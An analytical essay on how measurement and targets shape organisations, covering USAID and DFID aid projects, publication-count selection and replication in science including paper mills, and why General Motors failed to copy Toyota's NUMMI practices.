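A 1993 law required every federal agency to set measurable goals and report on them. Brian Atwood, who then ran USAID, applied it more zealously than other agencies did. The State Department was trying to absorb USAID, and he hoped that good figures would show that aid worked. He later complained that inspectors wanted goals every six months and used them to shut down programmes that needed five or ten years. In 1999 researchers at George Mason University began scoring the reports of 24 federal agencies, and USAID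 came first. Critics still said that it couldn't demonstrate results. Natsios credits Hillary Clinton, then First Lady, with saving it from the merger, so her support may have helped the agency more than its indicators did.

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the White House asked USAID every month how fast it was spending. Consulting Afghans slowed spending, so officers had a reason to hire large contractors instead. The Pentagon wanted to judge Afghan education by the number of schools built. The army built schools quickly, but the education ministry often had no teachers to put in them. USAID preferred to count pupils, girls, textbooks and teachers who came to work, though Natsios admits that even these numbers didn't show whether children were learning.

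### Honig's nine agencies

Natsios argues from experience, but the political scientist Dan Honig tried to test whether projects do better under looser control. For *Navigation by Judgment* (Honig 2014), he collected ratings of more than 14,000 projects by nine agencies over fifty years. The main analysis in *When Reporting Undermines Performance* (Honig 2018) covers 9,312 projects in 140 countries, because his index of political instability starts only in 1994. USAID isn't among the nine because it did not give its projects an overall rating.

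Honig scored each agency's autonomy from 0 to 1, using surveys that monitored an international agreement on aid. Two indicators reflect how secure the agency is in its own country: whether it spends what it forecast, and whether recipients may buy from firms outside the donor country. The others reflect its willingness to give up control, for instance by using the recipient government's accounting and purchasing systems. None directly measures how much freedom field staff have, so Honig asked 28 aid experts to rate that. Their ratings mostly agreed with his scores (correlation 0.73).

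A project's success is a rating from 1 to 6, which covers its effectiveness, its efficiency and whether its benefits are likely to last, among other things. Agency staff, the agency's evaluation office or outside evaluators give the rating. One agency's 4 may be another's 3, so Honig compares each agency's projects only with one another. He measures a country's unpredictability with the State Fragility Index, which runs from 0 to 25 and is higher for less stable countries. His simplest regression gives:

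change in rating per point of fragility = −0.170 + 0.205 × autonomy

The least autonomous agency scores 0.56 for autonomy. If it moves its work from a country like Armenia to one like Nigeria, which was ten points more fragile in 2014, the formula predicts that its average project rating will fall by about 0.55. For DFID, the most autonomous agency at 0.80, the predicted fall is 0.06. Honig can tell from this whose ratings fell less in more fragile countries, but not which agency ran better projects overall.

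He attributes the difference to what field staff know but cannot prove. If a training scheme depends on a country's youth minister, an officer who lives there may sense that the minister is about to lose his job, and start working with career civil servants who will outlast him. Under tight control she cannot act on a hunch she can't document, and after a while she has no reason to gather such information. In a stable country the original plan is more likely to stay sensible, so a target based on it does less harm.

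In the 2014 version, Honig also found that the advantage of autonomy was concentrated in work such as strengthening institutions, where outsiders have trouble verifying results, rather than in work such as road building. The official categories are crude, though. Vaccination shares a code with nutrition services and the strengthening of rural health systems, so he had to rely mainly on comparing infrastructure with related work that is harder to observe.

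### How much depends on DFID

Honig also estimated the relation for each agency separately. The last column of the table shows how far an agency's ratings fall when fragility rises by ten points, measured in standard deviations of that agency's own ratings.

| Agency | Autonomy | Projects | Fall in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 0.56 | 586 | 0.25 |
| Global Fund (AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria) | 0.59 | 538 | 0.47 |
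| World Bank | 0.61 | 3,531 | 0.37 |
| GiZ (German technical aid) | 0.67 | 108 | 0.53 |
| KfW (German development bank) | 0.67 | 1,052 | 0.33 |
| JICA (Japan) | 0.67 | 672 | 0.22 |
| Asian Development Bank | 0.67 | 999 | 0.67 |
| International Fund for Agricultural Development | 0.68 | 31 | 0.18 |
| DFID | 0.80 | 1,795 | 0.02 |

DFID stands out, but the other eight agencies show no clear pattern. The European Commission, with the least autonomy, lost much less than the Asian Development Bank did. A line through those eight points alone would be almost flat, sloping slightly in the opposite direction to the one Honig predicts. Some of the estimates are rough, especially the one based on 31 projects, and Honig's main regression uses the individual projects and passes many checks. Still, the data may mainly show that DFID coped well with unstable countries, and DFID differed from the others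 in more than its autonomy.

Another weakness is that the data would look the same if DFID's staff rated projects in dangerous places more generously. Honig allowed for who had done the rating, and the result hardly changed. He also read the World Bank's files on about a dozen projects without knowing their ratings, and his own ratings never differed from the official ones by more than a point. This supports the World Bank's ratings, but not necessarily DFID's. The sample also includes none of the ten agencies with the lowest autonomy scores, where the problem ought to be worst. USAID scored 0.36, which put it 30th of 33.

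### Training sessions and resident advisers

Honig compared USAID with DFID directly by studying pairs of projects in South Africa and Liberia. In the mid-2000s both agencies tried to help South African towns provide better services and improve their accounting, billing and debt management. Both worked through contractors.

USAID's contractors sent trainers on agreed days to hold sessions, often in conference rooms, and record how many people attended. DFID's contractors placed advisers in the towns for two or three years, and the advisers set the goals they would report on. USAID had considered a similar approach but rejected it at first, partly because it would have been hard to measure consistently.

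USAID's figures were accurate, because the trainers gave the sessions and municipal staff attended them. But the trainers had no authority over the staff, who sometimes said they were too busy. Members of the project team believed the training was failing but carried on because they had a target to reach. One person involved called it counting "bums on seats". Holding sessions you believe are useless, just to reach a target, is a form of gaming even if every record is accurate.

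DFID's advisers often, but not always, found ways to improve how a town was run. Honig judges the project substantially more successful than USAID's, based on interviews with staff and the people they were helping. USAID later placed some advisers in towns too, reportedly because South African officials had noticed the difference. USAID required these advisers to report things that outsiders could verify, such as meetings held and guidelines drafted.

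South Africa was fairly stable, so Honig considers this a hard case for his theory. But interviews can't show whether the better results were worth the money. An adviser who stays for two years costs far more than a trainer who stays for a day, and USAID's project reached many towns.

Liberia's health ministry had not produced a financial statement for over a decade when its minister asked for help in 2006. USAID initially declined. DFID helped set up a financial office, and DFID staff soon saw that the wrong people were running it. They arranged replacements before any performance data existed, and by 2014 the office was doing well.

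Judgement of this kind works only if the person using it is competent and wants the project to succeed. IGC's *Choices, choices*, a blog post about Honig's book, points out that he assumes staff are motivated, and suggests that agencies need to hire better. Giving field officers more freedom also gives them more room to be lazy, prejudiced or corrupt. Honig accepts this, and describes autonomy as a second-best strategy for places where control does even more damage.

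### Nigerian civil servants

In *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (2018), the economists Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger studied about 4,700 public projects run by 63 organisations in the Nigerian civil service. They avoided the problem of self-rated success by using independent engineers' assessments of how much of each project was complete. The engineers found that 38 per cent of the projects had never started. Rasul and Rogger then surveyed the organisations about how they managed their staff.

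Rasul and Rogger found that completion rates were about 18 per cent higher where an organisation gave its officials one standard deviation more autonomy, and about 14 per cent lower where it used one standard deviation more incentives and monitoring. This supports Honig's general view but fits less well with his finding about roads, because many of the Nigerian projects were construction work that an inspector could easily check. Rasul and Rogger suggest that officials had several tasks and that the incentives were badly targeted. Managers may also monitor officials more closely when projects are already going wrong, in which case the monitoring would be a result of the failure.

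### Counting patients

Some aid programmes do well under central control and constant counting. In 2003 President Bush asked Congress for $15 billion over five years to fight HIV, aiming to treat at least two million people and prevent seven million infections. Randall Tobias, a former head of the drug company Eli Lilly, ran the programme, known as PEPFAR. He gave it much the same design in every country and had clinics count each person who came for antiretroviral drugs, which keep people with HIV alive.

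This count did little to distort the clinics' work, because a clinic that wanted a higher number had to give the drugs to more people, and most of them needed the drugs to survive. Natsios notes that the count was too high because many patients never came back. Counting those still in treatment a year later would correct most of that error. A good count is harder to find for the South African towns. If the measure were the revenue a town collects, officials could raise it by overcharging poor households.

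Natsios concedes that PEPFAR was a great success as disaster relief. In 2005 he even agreed to run a new malaria programme the same way, provided the White House gave it to USAID, and infections fell. But he objected that neither programme did much to build health services that could survive without American money. The journalist Laurie Garrett had warned in 2007 that such programmes would collapse once the charity stopped. Both were right that a count of patients doesn't show whether services would last without aid. But keeping millions of people alive is surely a transformation, so Natsios's rule that measurable programmes transform least has at least one large exception.

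### What happened to the two agencies

Boris Johnson's government merged DFID into the Foreign Office in September 2020. Johnson complained that people had treated British aid as a "giant cashpoint in the sky", and that Britain gave as much to Zambia as to Ukraine, though Ukraine mattered more to European security. His complaints were about whom the aid served and had little to do with DFID's record of running projects.

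USAID closed five years later. President Trump froze most foreign aid in January 2025, on his first day back in office. In March his Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced that the government was cancelling 83 per cent of USAID's programmes, and in July the State Department took over the remainder. USAID had spent most of the period since the end of the Cold War collecting figures to prove that its work achieved results, but Rubio said that it had little to show for that work.

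Neither USAID, with its good reports, nor DFID, with its steady results in difficult countries, survived. But two cases can't establish that results never help, and a good record may protect an agency from threats smaller than a hostile government. Popular programmes seem to have had some protection. In July 2025 senators removed a $400 million cut to PEPFAR from a bill that cancelled other aid. PEPFAR had both real results and impressive numbers, so it is unclear which persuaded the senators. The protection was incomplete, though, because the freeze in January had already closed clinics and interrupted treatment, much as Garrett had feared.

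Both agencies ultimately depended on politicians who were not much influenced by metrics or results. Programmes whose outputs could be counted gained a larger share of USAID's budget while it existed, but this did not make the agency as a whole more likely to survive.

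## Science: selection by publication counts

Politicians who pay for foreign aid usually can't tell a good project from a bad one, but the people who award posts and grants in science are mostly scientists. A committee hiring a biologist could read every candidate's papers and judge whether the findings are likely to be true, but committees often count the papers instead. The laboratories that publish most then train more of the next generation of scientists.

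### Why committees count papers

Universities award many more PhDs than there are permanent academic posts. Evolutionary biologists hired in 2005 by the CNRS, France's national research organisation, had published 12.5 papers on average, while those hired in 2013 had published 22. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, cite these figures as a sign of growing competition, although part of the rise may come from larger teams, which put more names on each paper. They also quote the physicist Peter Higgs, who won a Nobel Prize for work he did in the 1960s and thought no university would hire him today because he wouldn't seem productive enough. Their evidence about hiring committees is largely anecdotal, and they say the weight given to publication counts varies between fields.

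Counting papers saves hiring committees time. If a hundred people apply for a post and each has written twenty papers, nobody on the committee will read all two thousand. Committees may also use citations, often through the h-index, which is the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. But young researchers have had little time to collect citations, and citations can also mislead. One group of researchers wrote six fake papers that heavily cited the group's own work and put them on a university website. After Google indexed them, the researchers' h-indices on Google Scholar rose dramatically.

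Whether a finding is true becomes clear long after publication, if at all. By one estimate, other researchers try to replicate less than 1 per cent of psychological research, and scientists go on citing discredited findings because they don't know the findings have been discredited. Journals also prefer results that support a new hypothesis, and many researchers who find nothing don't submit their work. A laboratory can therefore publish more by making more real discoveries or by mistaking chance results for discoveries more often.

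### A model in which nobody cheats

Smaldino and McElreath built a computer model to find out what happens when publication counts decide which laboratories are copied. It contains 100 laboratories, each with two main traits. Power (W) is the probability that a laboratory detects an effect that really exists. Effort (e), which runs from 1 to 100, is the care it takes to avoid false results. Care takes time, so the probability that a laboratory starts a study in any round is:

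h = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀ e

One new hypothesis in ten is true. A laboratory that tests a false one still gets a positive result with probability:

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

All laboratories start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives a false-positive rate (α) of 5 per cent. Journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones. At the end of each round, the program draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then draws another ten and copies the one that has gained the most from publishing. The copy inherits its parent's traits, sometimes with a small random change. Smaldino and McElreath ran the simulation 50 times, for a million rounds each, and averaged the results.

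When they let power change, both power and the false-positive rate rose to 1, so laboratories declared every hypothesis true. They thought no real laboratory could get away with this, since outsiders can check some aspects of power, such as the number of subjects. They therefore fixed power at 0.8 and let only effort change. Effort then fell, and false discoveries increased. Their formulas imply the following output for one laboratory over 1,000 rounds.

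| Effort | Studies | Papers with true findings | Papers with false findings | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 625 | 50 | 28 | 36% |
| 15 | 765 | 61 | 138 | 69% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 80 | 600 | 88% |

A laboratory at the lowest level of effort publishes almost nine times as many papers as one at the starting level. It also makes more true discoveries, because it tests more hypotheses, but readers can't tell which 80 of its 680 papers are correct.

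These laboratories are all honest, and unlike the competitors in Braganza's simulation, who choose how hard to work, they don't respond to rewards. For example, a student might learn from her supervisor that thirty subjects are enough for an experiment, believe it, get plenty of positive results, and teach the same rule to her own students. A colleague who learned to use three hundred subjects would publish less and never get a laboratory. The rule spreads by selection alone, and a course in research ethics would not stop it, because everyone involved is already honest.

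### Replication with a heavy penalty

Scientists who worry about false findings often recommend more replication, so Smaldino and McElreath added it to their model under assumptions that favoured it. Journals accepted every replication regardless of its result, and each earned half a point, compared with one point for a new finding. A laboratory gained another tenth of a point if a replication confirmed its finding and lost 100 points if the replication failed. Effort declined more slowly, but it still fell to the minimum even when half of all studies were replications.

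To see why, they compared careful laboratories (effort 75) with careless ones (effort 15) in a simpler version of the model without copying. With enough replication, the careful laboratories scored better on average. But the highest scores belonged to careless laboratories that had not been caught, like the lucky gamers in the earlier sketch of rare failures. In the full model, the top scorers are the ones that get copied. Real science may be similar in this respect, since graduates of a few elite universities fill most new permanent research posts.

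The formulas suggest a second reason, which is that the laboratories doing the replications are also becoming careless. A replication exposes a false finding 95 per cent of the time at an effort of 75, but only a third of the time at an effort of 1, because the second laboratory is prone to the same mistake as the first. True findings fail a fifth of replications in both cases, so as effort falls, the penalty distinguishes less between good work and bad.

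Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model from its written description and found a coding error that affected part of the original analysis. The program had ignored laboratories' replication rates in the runs where laboratories were supposed to develop their own. When the team corrected the error, replication rose to nearly all research after about 730,000 rounds and then declined.

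The rewards explain this detour. Leaving penalties aside, a replication always earned half a point, but a careful laboratory's test of a new hypothesis gave a publishable result only one time in eight. Quick replications earned as much as careful ones, so effort fell. Once effort reached its minimum, 68 per cent of new hypotheses gave positive results, and testing them again earned more than replication. The false-positive rate ended at 0.67, close to the original result, and the main conclusion survived. The error had remained for more than six years in a well-known paper about unreliable research, and Kohrt and colleagues doubt that a simple review of the code would have caught it.

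If selection by publication counts causes the decline, weakening the link between those counts and funding should slow it. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, argue that open science practices and awarding some grants partly by lot could help.

### When careful laboratories win

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, care brings a laboratory no publications. It only prevents false results, which count as much as true ones. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, which appeared in a journal the following year, changed this assumption. They let effort also improve a laboratory's choice of hypotheses, because a researcher who reads widely and works out a theory can discard unlikely ideas before testing them:

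share of chosen hypotheses that are true = (b₀ + b₁(e − 1)) / e

b₀ is the share for a laboratory that makes the least effort, and b₁ is the share a laboratory approaches as its effort grows. In the main example, b₀ is 1 per cent and b₁ is 25 per cent. An effort of 2 already raises the share to 13 per cent.

The simulations covered three situations, all without replication. Effort collapsed when only weak hypotheses were available (1 per cent of them true), and also when every laboratory had unrestricted access to strong ones (25 per cent true). But when laboratories had to work to tell strong hypotheses from weak ones, effort rose, and false positives fell almost to the lowest rate that the field's methods allowed. When effort is near this high level, a laboratory that cuts corners chooses worse hypotheses, but its tests are still strict enough to reject most of them, so it publishes less.

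Good practice survives in this model only if a field's methods can achieve a low false-positive rate (no more than about 8 per cent in the main example) and its theory is good enough to separate likely hypotheses from unlikely ones. Replication can make up for some weakness in methods or theory. In one set of runs, effort collapsed without replication but rose when a tenth of all studies were replications. But laboratories mostly stopped replicating when left to themselves, so a funder or journal would have to require it.

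The bad outcome never disappears, and it brings greater rewards. The table applies Stewart and Plotkin's formulas to their main example, with a lowest possible false-positive rate of 4 per cent. It uses Smaldino and McElreath's figure for the time that effort takes, and is based on the assumption that careful laboratories miss no true effects.

| Effort | Papers per 100 rounds | Papers with true findings |
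|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21 | 18 |
| 2 | 19 | 12 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 |

A laboratory that reduces its effort from 7 to 2 publishes fewer papers, but one that abandons all care publishes five times as many. Effort in the simulations changes by only one step at a time, so a careful laboratory has difficulty reaching the lowest level, and the good outcome is fairly safe from gradual decline. It would be much less safe from people who skip the research altogether, unless journals or colleagues noticed.

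### How many findings hold up

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) describe the largest recent test in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. They attempted to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. They counted a replication as successful if it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. By this standard, 49 per cent of papers and 55 per cent of claims replicated. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

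The replications were large enough that they should nearly always have detected effects of the original size, so small samples don't explain most of the failures. The effects were bound to shrink somewhat, because the researchers chose only positive results to repeat, and results helped by luck tend to be weaker the second time. A failed replication doesn't prove that the original was false, since the second study may differ in some way that matters.

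The replication rate depends heavily on what counts as success. Across the 13 criteria Tyner and colleagues applied, it ranged from 29 to 75 per cent. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to judge whether the replication succeeded. When he combined each pair and corrected for possible bias in the original, between 59 and 81 per cent of pairs still showed some effect. *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research* reports that 28 per cent of the studies in a sports science project replicated successfully. On statistical significance alone, the figure was 56 per cent, according to *Reflections on Conducting a Large Replication Project in Sports and Exercise Science*.

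Real science is in better condition than science at the end of Smaldino and McElreath's model. If 88 per cent of published findings were false, replications as large as these would have succeeded only about one time in seven. But we can't tell from a success rate of one half how careful scientists are. In the model, half of published findings would be true if careful laboratories tested hypotheses of which 6 per cent were true, or if the lowest-effort laboratories tested hypotheses of which 45 per cent were true. Nobody knows which case is closer to psychology.

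The data also show no decline. In the papers that Tyner and colleagues tested, replication rates did not differ significantly by year of publication. Smaldino and McElreath themselves collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect a small effect was only 24 per cent, so a typical study would have missed such an effect three times out of four. The psychologist Jacob Cohen complained about low power in 1962, and many others did after him, but power neither rose nor fell in the following decades. Selection may have lowered power in these fields before the records begin, or committees that read papers may have offset the effect of committees that count them.

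Later reforms have so far had little visible effect on replication rates. *A meta-perspective on reproducibility and replication rates* (Villaseñor Agúndez and Nax, 2026) compared 31 replication projects and found no general improvement over time. Even repeating a paper's calculations on the original data can be hard. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports that 67 teams checked 64 articles published in a leading psychology journal in 2024 and 2025. Starting from the raw data, the teams could fully reproduce the results of only 28 per cent of the articles. These checks tested whether the analysis was sound and well documented, and even results that passed might not hold with new subjects.

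### Papers for sale

The laboratories in both models at least test their hypotheses. Paper mills fabricate papers and sell them to researchers who need publications. These customers gain papers without doing any research, a jump to minimal effort that the careful laboratories in Stewart and Plotkin's model rarely make.

Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, studied how this trade is organised by combining dozens of lists of papers that experts had identified as probable mill products. In *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise*, their account of the work, they report that the yearly number of such papers has doubled every 1.5 years, while the number of all scientific articles has doubled every 15. If both rates continued for 15 years, the yearly number of suspected mill papers would grow about a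 thousandfold, while the number of all articles would double.

They caution that their collection covers fields and years unevenly, and that experts have no standard definition of a paper mill. Some of the growth may also reflect more people looking for fakes. But most fakes probably escape notice. The team estimates that the true number of mill papers may be 100 times the number they identified (New York Times, 2025).

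Publishers do sometimes act against paper mills. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* describes how the publisher Wiley, after buying Hindawi, retracted nearly 11,000 papers suspected of coming from mills and closed 19 journals over two years. The same article cites an estimate of more than 400,000 suspected mill papers in the past 20 years. A retraction may come too late to affect the career of an author who has already been hired.

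Language models have made fabrication cheaper. Mills that employed people with PhDs to prepare manuscripts now also have AI write them, according to *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, a journal editor's account from 2026. The editor adds that mills produce new papers from data that honest researchers have made public, sometimes inventing or altering results. Open science, which reformers promote as a remedy for false findings, therefore also helps the mills. *AI-Generated Scientific Papers*, another commentary from 2026, puts the output of fake papers at hundreds of thousands a year. That could be true only if most fakes go undetected. Both commentaries are better evidence of what people in publishing fear than of how many machine-written papers exist.

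Singer (2025), in *Confronting the inevitable*, points out that the cost of producing another fake paper is approaching zero while peer review remains expensive. He adds that software can help detect fraud, for instance by finding implausible connections between authors and editors. Whether detection can keep up will depend partly on who pays for it. A university that ranks its staff by publications has little reason to pay for checks that might show some of those publications are fake.

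### Drug companies that needed the findings to be true

A drug company loses its investment if it develops a treatment from a false finding, so it has good reason to repeat the experiment first. For example, a drug might cost £20 million to develop and be worth £50 million if the published finding is true and nothing otherwise. If a quarter of such findings are true, the company can expect to lose £7.5 million on each drug it develops without checking. If it first spends £1 million on a reliable replication and drops the findings that fail, it can expect to gain £6.5 million for each finding it considers. A hiring committee that paid for the same check would see little of the benefit.

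Researchers at two drug companies, Bayer and Amgen, reported that they could not replicate many published findings in cancer biology and other early-stage medical research. Rodgers and Collings (2021) write in *What have we learned?* that these reports contributed to widespread concern about such research by 2014. The findings had passed peer review and added to researchers' publication counts, but many failed when companies with money at stake tried to use them.

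The drug companies behaved as Ngo would expect of organisations that face a reality test. But the laboratories that had published the findings didn't face that test. When a company quietly abandons a project, it protects its own money, and the academics keep their papers, citations and posts. The company's test would affect selection among laboratories only if the company published its failures and committees took notice, or if it gave future contracts to laboratories whose work had held up.

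Outsiders who try to do the same checking in public face practical obstacles. A project to replicate cancer research planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers but completed only 50, from 23 papers. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) report in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* that the data needed to calculate the original effect size were publicly available for only 4 of the 193 experiments.

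Strict checking can also do harm. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare early cancer research to a diagnostic machine that selects treatments for clinical trials. They agree that it currently lets through many findings that don't replicate, but they also ask how well it detects real effects. A company that drops every finding it can't repeat will sometimes drop a treatment that works, and it will probably never learn of the mistake because nobody will test the treatment on patients.

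## General Motors and Toyota: a market that rewarded what was hard to measure

Laboratories rarely suffer when a drug company finds that their published results were wrong. Car makers are more likely to suffer for their mistakes, because the drivers who discover a car's faults also choose which car to buy next. If Ngo was right that organisations suffer for neglecting what matters, we should see this in the car market.

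General Motors (GM) was once the world's largest car maker and, according to Helper and Henderson (2014), had a reputation as the best-managed company anywhere. Its share of the American market fell from 46 per cent in 1980 to 20 per cent in 2009, the year it went bankrupt. The 1980 figure is from the published article; the abstract of an earlier version, Henderson (2014), *Management Practices, Relational Contracts and the Decline of General Motors*, gives 62.6 per cent. Toyota and Honda gained share over the same period with cars that were more reliable and cost less to make.

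### The line and the cord

On a GM assembly line in the 1960s and 1970s, a worker might tighten the same few bolts every 60 seconds for eight to ten hours a day. Engineers and supervisors designed the work, and a separate department checked cars for faults after they left the line. Managers had a production schedule to meet. According to a 2010 documentary by the radio programme This American Life about a GM factory in Fremont, California, the rule there was never to stop the line. *NUMMI* (Unangst, 2018) quotes the documentary's account of the result, hundreds of misassembled cars standing outside GM plants, some with parts missing. These cars presumably still counted towards the day's output, so letting them pass was a way of gaming the count.

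A plant manager can count the cars that leave the line and the minutes it stands still, but not the faults that a stoppage prevented. A badly fitted door may start to rattle two years later, when nobody can tell who fitted it. Managers under pressure to meet the schedule kept the line moving, as the multitask model predicts.

GM also preferred easily measured savings when it designed cars. In the mid-1990s it showed the public a concept car called the Aztek, which attracted a lot of interest. To save money, GM then built the production version on the frame of an existing minivan, which spoiled its proportions. The Aztek won several awards for ugliness and never reached its modest sales targets.

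Toyota gave each assembly worker a cord to pull when they noticed a problem. At the plant it later ran in California, pulling the cord called the team leader, and the line stopped unless somebody pulled it again before the next car arrived. Stopping the line for a popular model could cost $10,000 a minute in lost profit. Toyota therefore had to trust workers to pull the cord only for good reasons, and workers had to trust their supervisors not to punish them for pulling it.

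Toyota treated its suppliers in a similar way. American car makers usually bought a part from as many as six to eight firms on one-year contracts, and chose mainly by price. Toyota kept its suppliers for years and often specified only a part's dimensions and performance, leaving them to design the rest. When a design changed, an American supplier could reopen the contract and charge heavily, whereas a Japanese supplier would make the change and settle the cost later. Helper and Henderson cite a study of American suppliers that sold to both Toyota and American car makers. Between 1990 and 1996, the average supplier cut defects by 50 per cent in the parts it made for Toyota, but by only 26 per cent in those for its largest American customer.

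### One workforce under two managements

GM closed the Fremont plant in 1982. It had been among GM's worst for productivity and quality, and workers had more than 700 unresolved grievances. In 1984 GM and Toyota reopened it as a joint venture called New United Motor Manufacturing, or NUMMI. GM wanted to learn Toyota's methods, and Toyota wanted experience with American workers and suppliers. Toyota ran the factory. *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (Adler, 1992) reports that about 85 per cent of the workers came from the old plant. The same union represented them, with the same local leaders.

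John Krafcik, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared both versions of the Fremont plant with GM's factory in Framingham, Massachusetts, and Toyota's Takaoka factory in Japan. His comparison began an international study of car factories, whose history MacDuffie and Pil (2012) recount. The table combines figures from Adler and from Helper and Henderson. The figures for the old Fremont plant are from its last years under GM, and the others are from the mid-1980s.

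| | Fremont under GM | Framingham (GM) | Fremont as NUMMI | Takaoka (Toyota) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work per car | 43.1 | 40.7 | 20.8 | 18.0 |
| Reliability score from *Consumer Reports* (higher is better) | 2.6–3.0 | 2.1–3.0 | 3.6–3.8 | 3.8–4.0 |
| Assembly defects per 100 cars | – | 130 | – | 45 |
| Absenteeism | 20–25% | – | 3–4% | – |

Some of the difference in hours comes from differences between the cars. After Krafcik adjusted for their size, the number of welds and other differences, Framingham needed 30.8 hours and NUMMI 19.6. NUMMI also built a Toyota design that was easy to assemble. But the plant used less automation than a typical GM plant making compact cars, so better machines can't explain the result. Krafcik had worked at NUMMI as a quality engineer, so he was not disinterested, though GM's own inspections and surveys of owners were consistent with his findings.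 John Shook, who helped train the workers for Toyota, recalls in an article for the Lean Enterprise Institute that the plant's quality went from GM's worst to its best in a year.

The workers were mostly the same people, but two years without jobs may have changed them. At the end of 1983, 40 per cent of those who had lost their jobs at Fremont were still unemployed, and those who had found work in other industries had taken pay cuts averaging about 40 per cent. Carlos Romero, an assembly worker, told Adler that managers kept reminding people that the plant could close again. George Nano, who led the union's bargaining committee, replied that many other plants had closed and laid off workers without a similar improvement, because their managers had never changed their approach. Labor Notes, a magazine for union activists, points to another GM factory in California, where workers who had not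 been through long unemployment rejected Toyota's methods.

Fear probably explains some of the drop in absenteeism, especially as NUMMI dismissed more than 80 people for missing work. It explains the quality of the cars less well. A worker afraid of losing his job has a reason to turn up and work fast, but also to keep quiet about a fault that would stop the line. Yet workers on NUMMI's final assembly line pulled the cord about 100 times a day.

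### Why General Motors could not copy what it saw

GM owned half of NUMMI, so it could send its managers to see the factory. One GM vice-president ordered a manager to photograph every square inch of it and make his own plant look the same. The manager could copy only the equipment this way, because photographs didn't capture the relations between workers and their supervisors.

Helper and Henderson argue that Toyota's methods depended on *relational contracts*. These are understandings that the parties can't fully specify in advance or prove in court, and that they keep because each wants the relationship to continue. A car plant typically has more than 500 work stations, and no rulebook could list every situation in which a worker should pull the cord. An auditor could check that a factory had installed cords, but not that workers felt free to use them. In some GM factories that installed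 the cord, supervisors yelled at workers who pulled it.

GM had trouble convincing workers that its promises were real. In 1984 it proposed more teamwork and joint problem solving, but a leaked memo then suggested that it planned to use the new contract to cut jobs. At a parts plant in Trenton, New Jersey, managers trained workers to track quality on charts and invited suggestions. Workers filled in the charts and sent in many ideas, but management had assigned nobody to read them. The workers soon went back to their old habits and were less willing to take part in the next experiment.

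Toyota made its promises believable by keeping them even when doing so was expensive. NUMMI had pledged not to lay anyone off except in a severe crisis. In 1988 it was using less than 60 per cent of its capacity because its cars sold poorly, but it laid off nobody and put surplus workers into training and improvement projects. GM, by contrast, announced in 1991 that it would close 21 plants and eliminate 74,000 jobs after losing nearly $5 billion in North America. Its next head of purchasing demanded steep price cuts from suppliers and showed their designs to competitors. In 1989 suppliers had trusted GM more than they trusted Ford or Chrysler, but by 1993 they no longer thought they could trust it.

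GM was also slow for reasons that had little to do with unwritten promises. Throughout the 1970s its managers attributed Japanese success to low wages and dismissed evidence that Toyota was more productive. Labor Notes, in *'This American Life' on Auto Workers*, argues that the American industry did adopt Toyota's system and got into trouble anyway. That may be true even if Helper and Henderson are right, because a company can introduce teams and cords everywhere without the trust that makes them useful. But this makes their explanation hard to test, since on their account any factory where the methods failed must have lacked the right relationships.

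### Labour costs and exchange rates

The popular explanation for GM's decline is that generous union contracts made its cars too expensive. An hour of labour, including health care and pensions for retired workers, cost GM as much as $73 in 2007, against about $48 for its Japanese competitors. Obligations to retired workers alone came to about $1,600 per car in 2005.

These costs were partly a result of the decline, because GM was spreading the pensions of a much larger company over fewer cars. Henderson and Helper (2016), in *Relational Contracts & the Decline of General Motors*, estimate that the costs would have been about $800 per car if GM had kept its 1980 market share. Buyers would also pay less for GM's cars, which in 2000 sold for $3,000 less on average than Toyotas and Hondas of similar size and equipment, a bigger handicap than the pensions. But GM may have skimped on its cars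 partly to pay for the pensions, so the two explanations are not entirely separate.

A weak yen made Japanese cars cheaper for Americans in the early 1980s and must have helped Toyota. But the yen rose steeply after 1985, and GM kept losing customers. Exchange rates also can't explain the price gap between nearly identical cars built at NUMMI, a Californian factory that made cars for both companies. Those with a Toyota badge sold for over 20 per cent more than those with a GM badge.

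### What Toyota did with its numbers

Toyota measured a great deal, so this was not a victory of trust over measurement. Its instructions specified which hand a worker should use to pick up each bolt. At NUMMI, workers timed one another with stopwatches to find the best way to do each job, and managers displayed everyone's attendance daily, including vice-presidents'. Toyota and Honda collected more data about their suppliers than GM did. Helper and Henderson therefore reject the view that an obsession with numbers ruined GM. They also doubt that GM cared only about the short term, since it spent more than $45 billion on acquisitions and automation between 1980 and 1985, more than Toyota and Honda were then worth together.

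They argue that Toyota used its figures, together with opinion and intuition, to find the causes of problems, whereas GM used its figures to control people. NUMMI's union contract barred managers from appraising individual workers or paying them performance bonuses after a 90-day probation. A worker whose suggestion eliminated the need for one job, saving the company about $50,000 a year, received about $70.

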